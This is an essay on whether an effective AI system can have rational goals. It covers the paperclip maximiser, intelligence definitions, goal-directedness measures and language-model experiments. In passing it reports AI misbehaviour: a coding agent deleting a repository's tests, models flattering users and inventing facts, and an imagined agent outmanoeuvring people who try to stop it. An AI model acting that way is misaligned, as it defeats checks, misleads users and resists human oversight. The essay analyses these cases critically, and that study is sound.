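# Can an AI that pursues its objectives effectively be said to have rational goals?

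## The claim that rationality sets goals and intelligence achieves them

Philosophers have long asked whether a goal can be rational or irrational, and artificial intelligence has added a new kind of case. People who build AI systems usually judge them by results, such as a chess program's wins or a trading program's profits. A system can do very well by such a measure while its aim looks pointless or worse. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what to call such a system. One common answer is that it is intelligent but not rational, because intelligence is the ability to achieve objectives, whatever they are, while rationality also includes setting the right ones. Others reply that goals cannot be rational or irrational, so a system that pursues a silly goal very well has made no mistake.

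The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003. It is an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can do science, run factories and outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to stop it, and it uses all these abilities to turn the available matter into paperclips. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) complains that such thought experiments tell us less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. That may be right as a point about forecasting, but an account of rational goals still has to explain why most people feel that something is wrong with this agent, and it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong.

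### Where the two words mean nearly the same

The definitions AI researchers use leave little room for a division of labour between rationality and intelligence. After surveying some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter condensed them into one sentence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel prefers a variant about achieving complex goals in complex environments, quoted in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015).

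Legg and Hutter wanted a notion that would cover humans, dogs, flies and robots alike, so they could not tie it to any particular goal. They could not do without goals either. With no objective at all, as they put it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. They took their way out from animal psychology. Nobody can explain to a rat what it is supposed to be doing, so the experimenter rewards the right behaviour with food. In the formal version of the definition, each environment likewise pays out a numerical reward, and the agent's score is

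$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. The measure is only a definition, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

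In this set-up the environment supplies the goal, and an agent gains nothing by asking whether the reward is worth having. The tester, never the agent, chooses the measure of success. Legg and Hutter knew that this choice matters, and remarked that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

The standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action it can expect to do best on a performance measure supplied by its designer, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treats the two as one, referring to a "formal theory of rational intelligence". If the words are used this way, the paperclip maximiser is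 a model of rationality, and calling it intelligent but irrational sounds confused.

Effectiveness and rationality differ slightly, partly because of luck and ignorance. A doctor who prescribes the right drug on the evidence, to a patient with an allergy nobody could have known about, has acted rationally but failed. Legg and Hutter's score counts the reward an agent collects, so it measures effectiveness, meaning how reliably a system achieves its aims across many circumstances. The textbook definition of rationality requires only the best choice given the information the agent has.

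The other gap concerns the paperclip maximiser. Legg and Hutter's formula sums over environments that reward different things, and an agent devoted to paperclips would collect little reward in an environment that rewarded staples, unless making staples helped it make paperclips later. It would be able to do well there but would have no motive to. Their verbal definition describes intelligence as an ability, but their formula measures the reward the agent would actually collect. People who call the paperclip maximiser highly intelligent are referring to its ability.

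### Thin and broad rationality

Outside AI, the word "rational" has a wider use. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster distinguished a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. Under the thin theory, an action is rational if it fits the agent's existing beliefs and desires and these don't contradict each other. The broad theory adds standards for the beliefs and desires themselves, beyond consistency. Elster judged desires mainly by how they came about. For example, the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because it cannot reach them, so circumstances have shaped its desire without its noticing.

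The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich brought the broad theory into psychology. In *Meta-Rationality in Cognitive Science*, Stanovich (2015) writes that most of the debate about human rationality has assumed a narrow view, which takes a person's current desires and goals as given, and that only a minority have refused to do so. Project Syndicate's *Rationality versus Intelligence* describes the broader notion as adopting appropriate goals, acting suitably given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. It adds that intelligence tests do not measure these capacities.

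On that list, rationality includes both choosing goals and pursuing them. The claim that rationality sets goals and intelligence achieves them therefore simplifies even the theory that best supports it. It would be more careful to say that an agent can be highly intelligent and still lack one part of rationality, the part concerned with appropriate goals. Whether an agent lacks that part depends on what makes a goal appropriate, and the list gives no standard for deciding this.

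Some writers keep the division between setting goals and achieving them but use different words for it. The philosopher Sasha Mudd attributes the choice of ends to intelligence in the Aeon essay *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (October 2026), while the computer scientist Edward Chang attributes it to wisdom. *Kant in the 21st Century* uses Kant's terms, in which practical freedom is the freedom to choose one's projects and technical freedom is the freedom to decide how to carry them out, and asks which of the two an AI has. The philosopher Tim Crane distrusts the vocabulary altogether. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that the idea of intelligence is problematic and that AI makers tend to understand it narrowly. The choice of words matters much less than whether choosing ends well is a skill beyond that of reaching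 them.

### Final goals and the senses of "rational"

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. The paperclip maximiser seeks steel only instrumentally, and would drop it if it found a better material. Instrumental goals are easy to criticise because we can check them against the goals they serve. If the steel is too brittle to bend into clips, the machine was mistaken to buy it, given its goal of making paperclips. The dispute is about final goals because they serve no further goal that we could check them against.

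"Rational" has at least three relevant senses. Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's goals, given one's beliefs. Structural rationality is consistency among an agent's preferences, beliefs and intentions, whatever their content. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea is structurally irrational. Substantive rationality is having goals that there is good reason to have.

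The paperclip maximiser is instrumentally rational by stipulation. It can also be structurally rational, since always preferring more paperclips to fewer is consistent. Anyone who calls it irrational because of what it wants must therefore mean that it is substantively irrational. People often overlook that this claim requires normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act or a goal whether or not they move the agent. The claim also implies that these reasons apply to the machine even though it is, by construction, indifferent to them.

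It also helps to keep apart three questions that the example tends to merge:

- Does the system have goals at all? A river reaches the sea very reliably without aiming at it.
- Are those goals rational, in the sense that there is good reason to pursue them for their own sake?
- Is the agent rational in holding them?

Whether a goal is worth pursuing is a separate question from whether a person has good reasons for holding it. Someone who devotes a career to curing malaria because a horoscope said so has a good goal but a bad reason for it. Someone raised from infancy to think that counting blades of grass is the highest human calling may have reasoned as well as anyone could from that upbringing, and the goal is still a poor one. Elster's concern with the origin of desires is mostly about the agent, while Stanovich's "appropriate goals" seems to be more about the goals themselves. The paperclip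 maximiser raises both questions, since its goal looks worthless and came from its designers rather than from its own reflection.

### What tests on people show

Some empirical evidence, all of it from humans, suggests that intelligence and rationality are distinct. Stanovich and colleagues built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a test battery that measures 20 components of rational thought and four thinking dispositions. Stanovich discussed the results with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview in Kaufman's newsletter, Beautiful Minds.

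| Component of rational thinking | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, numeracy with probabilities, judging a syllogism by its logic rather than by whether one believes the conclusion | .45 to .55 |
| Resisting framing effects and anchoring, avoiding overconfidence, evaluating informal arguments | .25 to .35 |
| Avoiding preference anomalies, temporal discounting | fairly low |

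A framing effect is a change in someone's choice when only the description of the options changes. Anchoring is the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Temporal discounting is valuing rewards less because they come later. A correlation of .5 means that differences in cognitive ability account for about a quarter of the differences in the other score, and a correlation of .3 means they account for about a tenth. So more intelligent people tend to do better on most of these tasks, with many exceptions. Stanovich reports that myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, is not correlated with intelligence at all.

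Part of the explanation is that the tasks differ. Intelligence tests have instructions meant to remove ambiguity, and their items seldom contain a tempting wrong answer. A typical problem from the research on biases does contain one, and people have to work out for themselves what kind of problem it is.

Kaufman doubts that the two abilities are so separate. Because single tests are noisy, psychologists often use latent factor analysis, which infers an unobserved common cause from how scores on many tests vary together. When Kaufman uses it to extract a general factor of intelligence and a general factor of rationality, the two correlate very strongly. Stanovich replies that the general factor of rationality does not correspond to anything. In Stanovich's view, intelligence may be a reflective concept, meaning one underlying ability that affects scores on many tests, but rationality is a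 formative concept, defined by its parts. Researchers define life stress in the same way, by adding up job loss, divorce, illness and bereavement. A bereavement adds to a person's stress without making divorce any more likely, so there is no reason to expect these events to share a hidden cause. Stanovich's group once published a single composite score for rationality, which Stanovich now counts among "my greatest regrets".

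The reply is reasonable, but if rationality is a bundle of separate skills, there is no longer one quantity called rationality that could differ from intelligence. Each of the 20 or so skills has to be compared with intelligence separately, and some are closely related to it while others are not. For a few probabilistic reasoning tasks, the correlation with cognitive ability is .50 to .60, even in the analyses that Stanovich accepts.

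The outcome of this exchange hardly matters to the question about goals, because the tests barely assess the choice of goals. Avoiding a framing effect means making the same choice when the same options are described differently. Probabilistic reasoning concerns beliefs. Tests of preference anomalies and temporal discounting come closest, since they concern what people want, but they assess whether choices are consistent or how a person trades now against later, not whether the thing wanted is worth wanting. A person who lived for collecting bottle tops could get full marks, and presumably so could the paperclip maximiser.

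Stanovich proposes criticising goals by using people's preferences about their own preferences, but the correlations are not evidence for or against this proposal. In the same interview, Stanovich is notably cautious about ranking other people's ends. Stanovich points out that nobody knows the optimal level of income inequality for a country, and that disputes about it come from differing values, not from one side's ignorance. Stanovich considers it the height of myside bias to think that everyone would agree with you if they were more intelligent, more rational or wiser. This is awkward for a defender of the broad theory. If greater rationality would not settle which of two opposed goals to adopt, then requiring goals to be "appropriate" cannot help much in choosing between them, though it might still rule out a goal like making paperclips.

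### Two restatements from 2026

Mudd's Aeon essay frames the claim through the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason serves the passions by finding means to ends it did not set, whereas Kant held that reason can also judge the ends. According to *Boards ask how a model performs* (Neely, 2026), Mudd traces much of the AI field back to Hume, because engineers grade an AI system on how well it optimises goals that come from outside. When intelligence is defined as optimisation, Kant's question of whether the end is worth pursuing is left, unnoticed, to whoever controls the objective function. In Mudd's phrase, "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". Ends that nobody has debated, such as profit, speed and engagement, become defaults.

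Mudd raises the same concern in other work. In a column for Prospect, Mudd warned that AI tempts people into a "merely instrumental view of intelligence", and a conference paper, *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, draws on Kant to argue that human intelligence differs fundamentally from artificial intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the Aeon essay, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, praises the clarity of the argument but disagrees with it, and observes that it leaves out Hume's moral sense. This omission matters because Hume's followers can accept everything Mudd says about objectives set by default, and deplore the practice, while holding that the person who finally chooses the objective does so from sentiment. The fact that somebody always has to choose the ends does not show that reason can choose them correctly.

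*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) turns the claim into an engineering proposal. It distinguishes intelligence, which optimises a specified objective, from wisdom, which governs whether that objective may be optimised at all. Chang calls for a separate layer above the optimiser that must make three things explicit before the system acts: how far ahead it counts consequences, whose welfare it counts, and which losses cannot be undone. The layer can then revise the objective, choose a reversible holding action, refuse, or pass the case to humans.

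Chang responds to an obvious objection, called the intelligence-completeness thesis in the paper. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider the people affected and avoid irreversible losses anyway, because these things are relevant to almost any goal. On this view, wisdom is intelligence with more computing power. Chang mainly replies that, as long as a paperclip maximiser's objective stays fixed, more optimisation gives it no authority to question that objective. Chang also cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and notes that language models have continued to flatter users and invent facts through several generations of more capable models.

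The paper's opening examples support its claim less than they seem to. In one, a patient relieves back pain with pills while the underlying injury gets worse. In the other, a coding agent told to clean up a repository deletes the tests. Chang presents both as intelligence without wisdom. But the pills are a poor means to the health the patient wants, and deleting the tests is a poor means to the working software the repository's owner wants. In both cases the final goal is sensible and only the instrumental goal is bad. An opponent who believes that only means can be irrational could therefore accept both examples without changing their view. Only the paperclip maximiser has a final goal that is itself in question, and Chang assumes without argument that this goal is bad.

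Chang also acknowledges that the paper has no formulas for its measures of wisdom and no empirical test, and that the line between intelligence and wisdom blurs in systems trained on records of human deliberation. Chang says the approach cannot compute moral truth, and leaves the revision of values to procedures that humans govern. A paperclip maximiser with this layer might well receive a better objective, but that objective would still come from somebody else.

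## Whether an effective system has goals at all

A goal can be rational or irrational only if it exists, and it counts for or against a system only if it belongs to that system. The paperclip maximiser meets both conditions by stipulation, but it isn't obvious that real systems meet either. Having a goal takes more than reliably reaching some end state, and there are two main accounts of what else is needed. On one, a system has a goal when we can predict its behaviour well by supposing it has one. On the other, a goal is a representation inside the system that steers what it does.

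### Goals as a tool of prediction

The first account is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system that this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls the general view interpretationism and illustrates it by noting that assuming beliefs, desires and rationality helps us explain the behavior of people but not of apples.

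The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this idea to fill a gap in a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves open what a goal is. Sutton's answer, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, is that a goal-seeking system is one we understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Whether a system has a goal then depends on the observer as well as the system. The person who lives with a thermostat does best to think of it as trying to keep the house at 20 degrees, while the technician who repairs it does better to think about switches and wiring.

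Accounts differ on whether taking the intentional stance towards a system commits us to saying that it really has goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy, whose success is no evidence that a language model really has intentions. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, takes minimal goals to be objective patterns of behaviour that an observer can discern by taking the stance. If goals were only a convenience for observers, calling a goal irrational would only criticise an observer's description. On Dung's account there is something real to criticise, because the system does keep bringing about one kind of state in many situations and despite disturbance.

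A pocket calculator fails Dung's test because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. A chess engine passes because we can often predict its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen. A thermostat also seems to pass, because it turns the heating on when an open window cools the room.

### Goals as representations

If a test for having goals counts a thermostat, it may be too easy. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as mental representations that control behaviour rationally and combine with other goals and with knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will train gradually, and will start stretching if they learn that it prevents injuries. Psychologists look for this flexibility in animals by making a reward worthless or moving it. If a rat soon stops running to where the water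 used to be, they infer that it was running there to get the water, whereas if it keeps going there, they infer that it was acting out of habit.

A thermostat's dial setting controls the heating, but the device can't combine that setting with other information, such as the fact that a window is open. A conventional chess engine combines a rule for scoring positions with a separate model of which moves lead to which positions, and searches for the move with the best result. If a programmer changes the value of a queen, the engine's play changes at once. Dung calls this goal-directed control and contrasts it with habitual control, in which a system has learned only which actions tend to succeed in which situations. A neural network that picks its chess moves without searching may play very well by something closer to habit. Two equally effective players could therefore differ in whether they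 have goals in this more demanding sense.

We can also require both internal representations and dispositions to act, as Goldstein and Levinstein do in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

### A language-model agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete map of a grid as text and had to move one step at a time to a goal square named in the prompt. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it handled an instrumental goal well.

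Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid with no key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

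The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of the squares and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two steps from their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map, but with only four possible moves, some of the agreement must be luck. It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes found. When the researchers edited the activations, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. On the second account, a goal has to steer behaviour. The experiment shows that the model contains information about the goal,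 but not that this particular representation steers its behaviour.

It is not obvious whose goal the agent is pursuing. The prompt sets the goal's content, since a different sentence would send the agent to a different square. The model contributes a general tendency to follow prompts, along with a bias toward keys. The designers wanted a useful product and trained the model accordingly, but a system need not share the aim it was built for, just as a mousetrap serves its owner's purpose without wanting to catch mice.

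A goal that comes from a prompt can still be the agent's own for the time being, much as an employee adopts a task from a manager. If the task is pointless, whoever wrote the prompt is at fault for its content, and we can assess only the model's readiness to take on such tasks. The attraction to keys is different because nobody in the experiment asked for it.

### A utility function for a falling stone

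It is tempting to settle the matter mathematically by saying that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function. Unfortunately everything passes this test. Let a history h be a complete record of what a system encounters and does, and define

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if, at every step of } h, \text{ the system does just what it would in fact do there}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

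Any system can be given a utility function on which it scores 1, the highest possible value. For example, if a stone is dropped from 20 metres and we ignore air resistance, its height after t seconds is 20 − 4.9t², and it lands after about two seconds. We can assign 1 to the history in which the stone follows this curve and then lies still, and 0 to every history in which it hovers, rises or drifts down slowly. The stone then maximises utility. If a ledge catches it halfway, we can also assign 1 to the history in which it comes to rest there.

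A utility function that ranks whatever a stone does highest predicts nothing, because we must know what the stone does before we can write the function down. The goal of being as low as possible can be stated without watching any stones, and it does predict that a stone will fall. But it also predicts that a stone on a ledge will look for a way off, which stones don't do. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) identifies the missing feature, which is that goal-directed agents reach the goal from many starting points and can typically get around obstacles. Theorems that derive utility functions from consistent preferences don't help here, because they start from preferences and we are asking whether the stone has any.

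*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways of blocking the trick. One is to forbid utility functions that refer to the system's own actions. The other is to penalise complicated ones, following Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine watching people cannot work out what they want just by preferring the simplest explanation of their behaviour. People make mistakes, so the machine has to infer both a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. Even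 if the machine knows π perfectly, it cannot recover R, because at least three absurd pairs of p and R always fit.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | A perfect planner who wants to do exactly this |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | A perfectly bad planner who wants to do anything but this |
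| Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | An agent that wants nothing |

The first reward is the stone's utility function applied step by step. Changing both signs also works with ordinary goals. Someone who takes an umbrella when it looks like rain may want to stay dry and plan well, or may want to get soaked and plan as badly as possible. Watching this person in other weather or other towns can't show which description is right, because both predict the same behavior in every situation.

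Simplicity might be expected to rule out the silly versions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the same shortest-program length that sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Their argument has four steps:

1. From any pair that fits the behaviour, we get π simply by running p on R. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. We can build each pair in the table from π with a few lines of code. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
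3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) also takes very little code, so a sensible pair and its opposite nearly tie.
4. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must record the person's biases in detail, such as why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. But the third step is a problem on its own, because an observer guided by simplicity could conclude that people want the opposite of what they actually want.

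We have to know a system's goals before we can measure its effectiveness. A machine that covers a continent with paperclip factories is extremely effective if its goal is to make paperclips, and extremely ineffective if its goal is to prevent them. If it has no reward at all, no outcome is better for it than any other, so it is neither effective nor ineffective. Legg and Hutter's score avoids this problem only because the tester supplies the reward.

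Inspecting a program's internals can show whether it searches over outcomes or only follows a fixed list of responses, which would count against some of the pairs. It is harder to tell from the internals whether a quantity is good or bad from the program's point of view. Engineers write some programs to maximise a reward and others to minimise a loss, and the two can behave identically. Nobody thinks that the second kind has loss as its goal and constantly fails to achieve it. We take loss to be bad from the program's point of view because the program avoids it, and that already assumes the program is fairly competent.

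### Interpretive charity

People mostly agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. Decades earlier, Donald Davidson had similarly argued that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, meanings and desires together, and can only start by assuming that the person is largely reasonable. In *Mental Events* (1970), he wrote that we look for a theory on which the person is, by our own standards, consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

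David Lewis made charity part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he pointed out that behaviour fits bizarre desires as well as ordinary ones. Someone who seems to want a long life might want one only if they were not born on a Monday, and otherwise want a life lasting an even number of weeks. For Lewis, the correct interpretation favours the reasonable desire, and this principle partly determines what the person desires rather than just helping us find out.

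If that is right, no agent could have completely unreasonable goals, because nothing would make it true that the agent had them. Having goals at all would then require some substantive rationality, though perhaps not much. Interpreters have to weigh charity against fit with behaviour. If a machine turns everything within reach into paperclips and gives up other projects whenever they get in the way, the paperclip goal fits its behaviour extremely well. The goal is odd, but it is simple and stable. Charity seems to rule out gerrymandered goals, like the one about Mondays, but not silly ones.

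A further worry about judging machines by our own standards is that we may read our assumptions into them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with dogs. We know that dogs want food, so we can infer from a dog's actions where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its drives, and the same outputs fit many combinations of the two. If we assume that the model wants roughly what a helpful person would want, our evidence about its goals is partly our own assumption. Even where behaviour does reveal something, we can infer only so much from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent in new environments, assuming that an internal model of the world guides what the agent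 does.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}$$

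Here s is the situation, a is the action, and π_β is a model agent that prefers actions with higher expected utility. The number β sets the strength of that preference. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is infinite, it always chooses the best action. Allowing any β means a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and smells which side the cheese is on. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

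A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be multiplied by a sign to make them negative. That would distinguish the two mice only if we assume that cheese is good, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

The measure gives the stone a score of zero if we describe the stone correctly, because it can do only one thing at each moment and there is nothing to predict. But if a modeller lists rising, hovering and falling as its options, and measures them against the goal of being low, the stone gets the highest possible score. The modeller has to decide beforehand what counts as a choice. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system with fixed responses is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a flexible enough class of utility functions. Scoring a language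 model on the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) generates sets of more and less goal-directed policies and compares how likely the observed policy is under each.

Both methods can mistake inability for lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have done by using all its abilities:

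$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{best performance with the same abilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

The models' abilities were estimated from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure each block as often as it liked with an inaccurate ruler. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's measuring skill allowed 19 cm, and it built 18 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) would be 0.75, because it achieved 3 cm of the possible 4 cm improvement over random.

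The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, often scored below 1. All of them measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Scores also differed from success. GPT-4o stacked blocks almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models on a longer task that included stacking.

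These results separate a model's ability from its use of that ability, which improves on a single success rate. They do not show why a model fails to use its full ability. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained models to keep answers short or to finish promptly. A low score may therefore reflect a second goal rather than a weak commitment to the first.

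Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective, partly because a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only later. Each added detail gives a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to tell which one the mouse has. Probes have the same problem because someone must first decide which goals to look for.

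A mouse's goal can be imprecise and still be about cheese rather than staples. But how we describe the goal affects how we judge its rationality. If the mouse wants cheese in order to stop being hungry, cheese is an instrumental goal and we can criticise it as a means. We can't do this if the mouse wants cheese for its own sake, and behaviour often fits both descriptions.

### Whether the goals are the system's own

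Some philosophers think it is a mistake to attribute goals to current AI, even when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start with the example of a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that a basic agent must interact with its environment, act without constant direction, and change its behaviour through experience. In their view, AI systems fall short because they optimise objectives that people specified in advance, and their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real".

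Formosa and colleagues make a second, more demanding claim about autonomy. An autonomous agent sets its own goals and can reflect on and revise its values. They compare current systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values come from outside, and add that the systems cannot question what training has given them.

The first claim is the weaker of the two. Natural selection gave the bacterium its goal, and the bacterium cannot revise it either, so the fact that a goal came from outside does not by itself show that it isn't genuine. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium keeps itself alive by its activity, while a program has nothing comparable at stake. That is a real difference, but they would still need to argue that only self-maintaining things can have goals. Their description of language models as purely reactive also fits a chatbot better than an agent that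 works through a long task and changes its plan when a step fails. These objections do not refute the second claim, because a system can have goals without being able to examine them.

Dung's account makes room for this by treating agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it involves | Dung's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking and maintaining certain states; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | All living things and chess engines, but not pocket calculators |
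| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and learning about the world | Animals and game-playing agents, but not ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody in between | Animals and some robots, but not a language model that only outputs text |
| Planning | Learning what will be useful later, and planning far ahead | Scrub jays and reinforcement learning agents |
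| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that the agent can reflect on | Humans and perhaps intelligent animals |

Dung regards minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for the other four dimensions, which can otherwise vary independently. For instance, giving a language model tools and a standing task raises its efficacy without making it better at reflecting on its reasons. It is also conceptually possible for a system to score highly on every dimension without being conscious.

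The first dimension is enough to give a system a goal that we can call worthwhile or pointless. Criticising the agent for holding that goal seems to require something like the last dimension, where an agent represents its reasons as reasons and can endorse or reject them. A chess engine could have a poor goal without being irrational for having it, because it doesn't evaluate whether chess is worth playing.

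## The view that only means can be rational

According to instrumentalism, reasoning only finds means to ends that people already have. People, unlike a chess engine, can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, but on this view they cannot answer by reasoning alone. If this is right, the paperclip maximiser's final goal is neither rational nor irrational, and the same is true of the goal of curing malaria for its own sake. Asking which final goals are rational would then be a category mistake, like asking what the number seven weighs.

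### Hume, Russell and Simon

Hume gives two arguments for limiting reason in this way in *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). One is about motivation. Reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects, and neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes. Learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who cares about neither. Reasoning also cannot resist an impulse, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reasoning produces none of its own. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where passions include desires as well as emotions.

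The other argument is that passions cannot conflict with reason because they cannot be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, Hume says, represents nothing. Being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall in this respect. So in Hume's view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not go against reason, and neither does someone who knowingly chooses what is worse for them. That would make prudence no more rational a goal than making paperclips.

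Hume overstates this, since anger is usually anger at somebody, and a desire for coffee is about coffee. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) describes a contrast that his followers can use to repair the argument. If the world doesn't fit my beliefs, I should change my beliefs, but if it doesn't fit my desires, I should change the world. A desire for paperclips is about paperclips, but it isn't a claim that could turn out to be mistaken.

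In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), Russell quotes Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions and fully endorses it. He says reason consists in choosing the right means to an end and has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Someone who wants to fly to New York has reason to avoid the plane to Constantinople, but reason doesn't settle whether they should want to go to New York. Russell allows that an aim is irrational if nobody could achieve it, but this is hardly an exception, since an impossible end has no suitable means.

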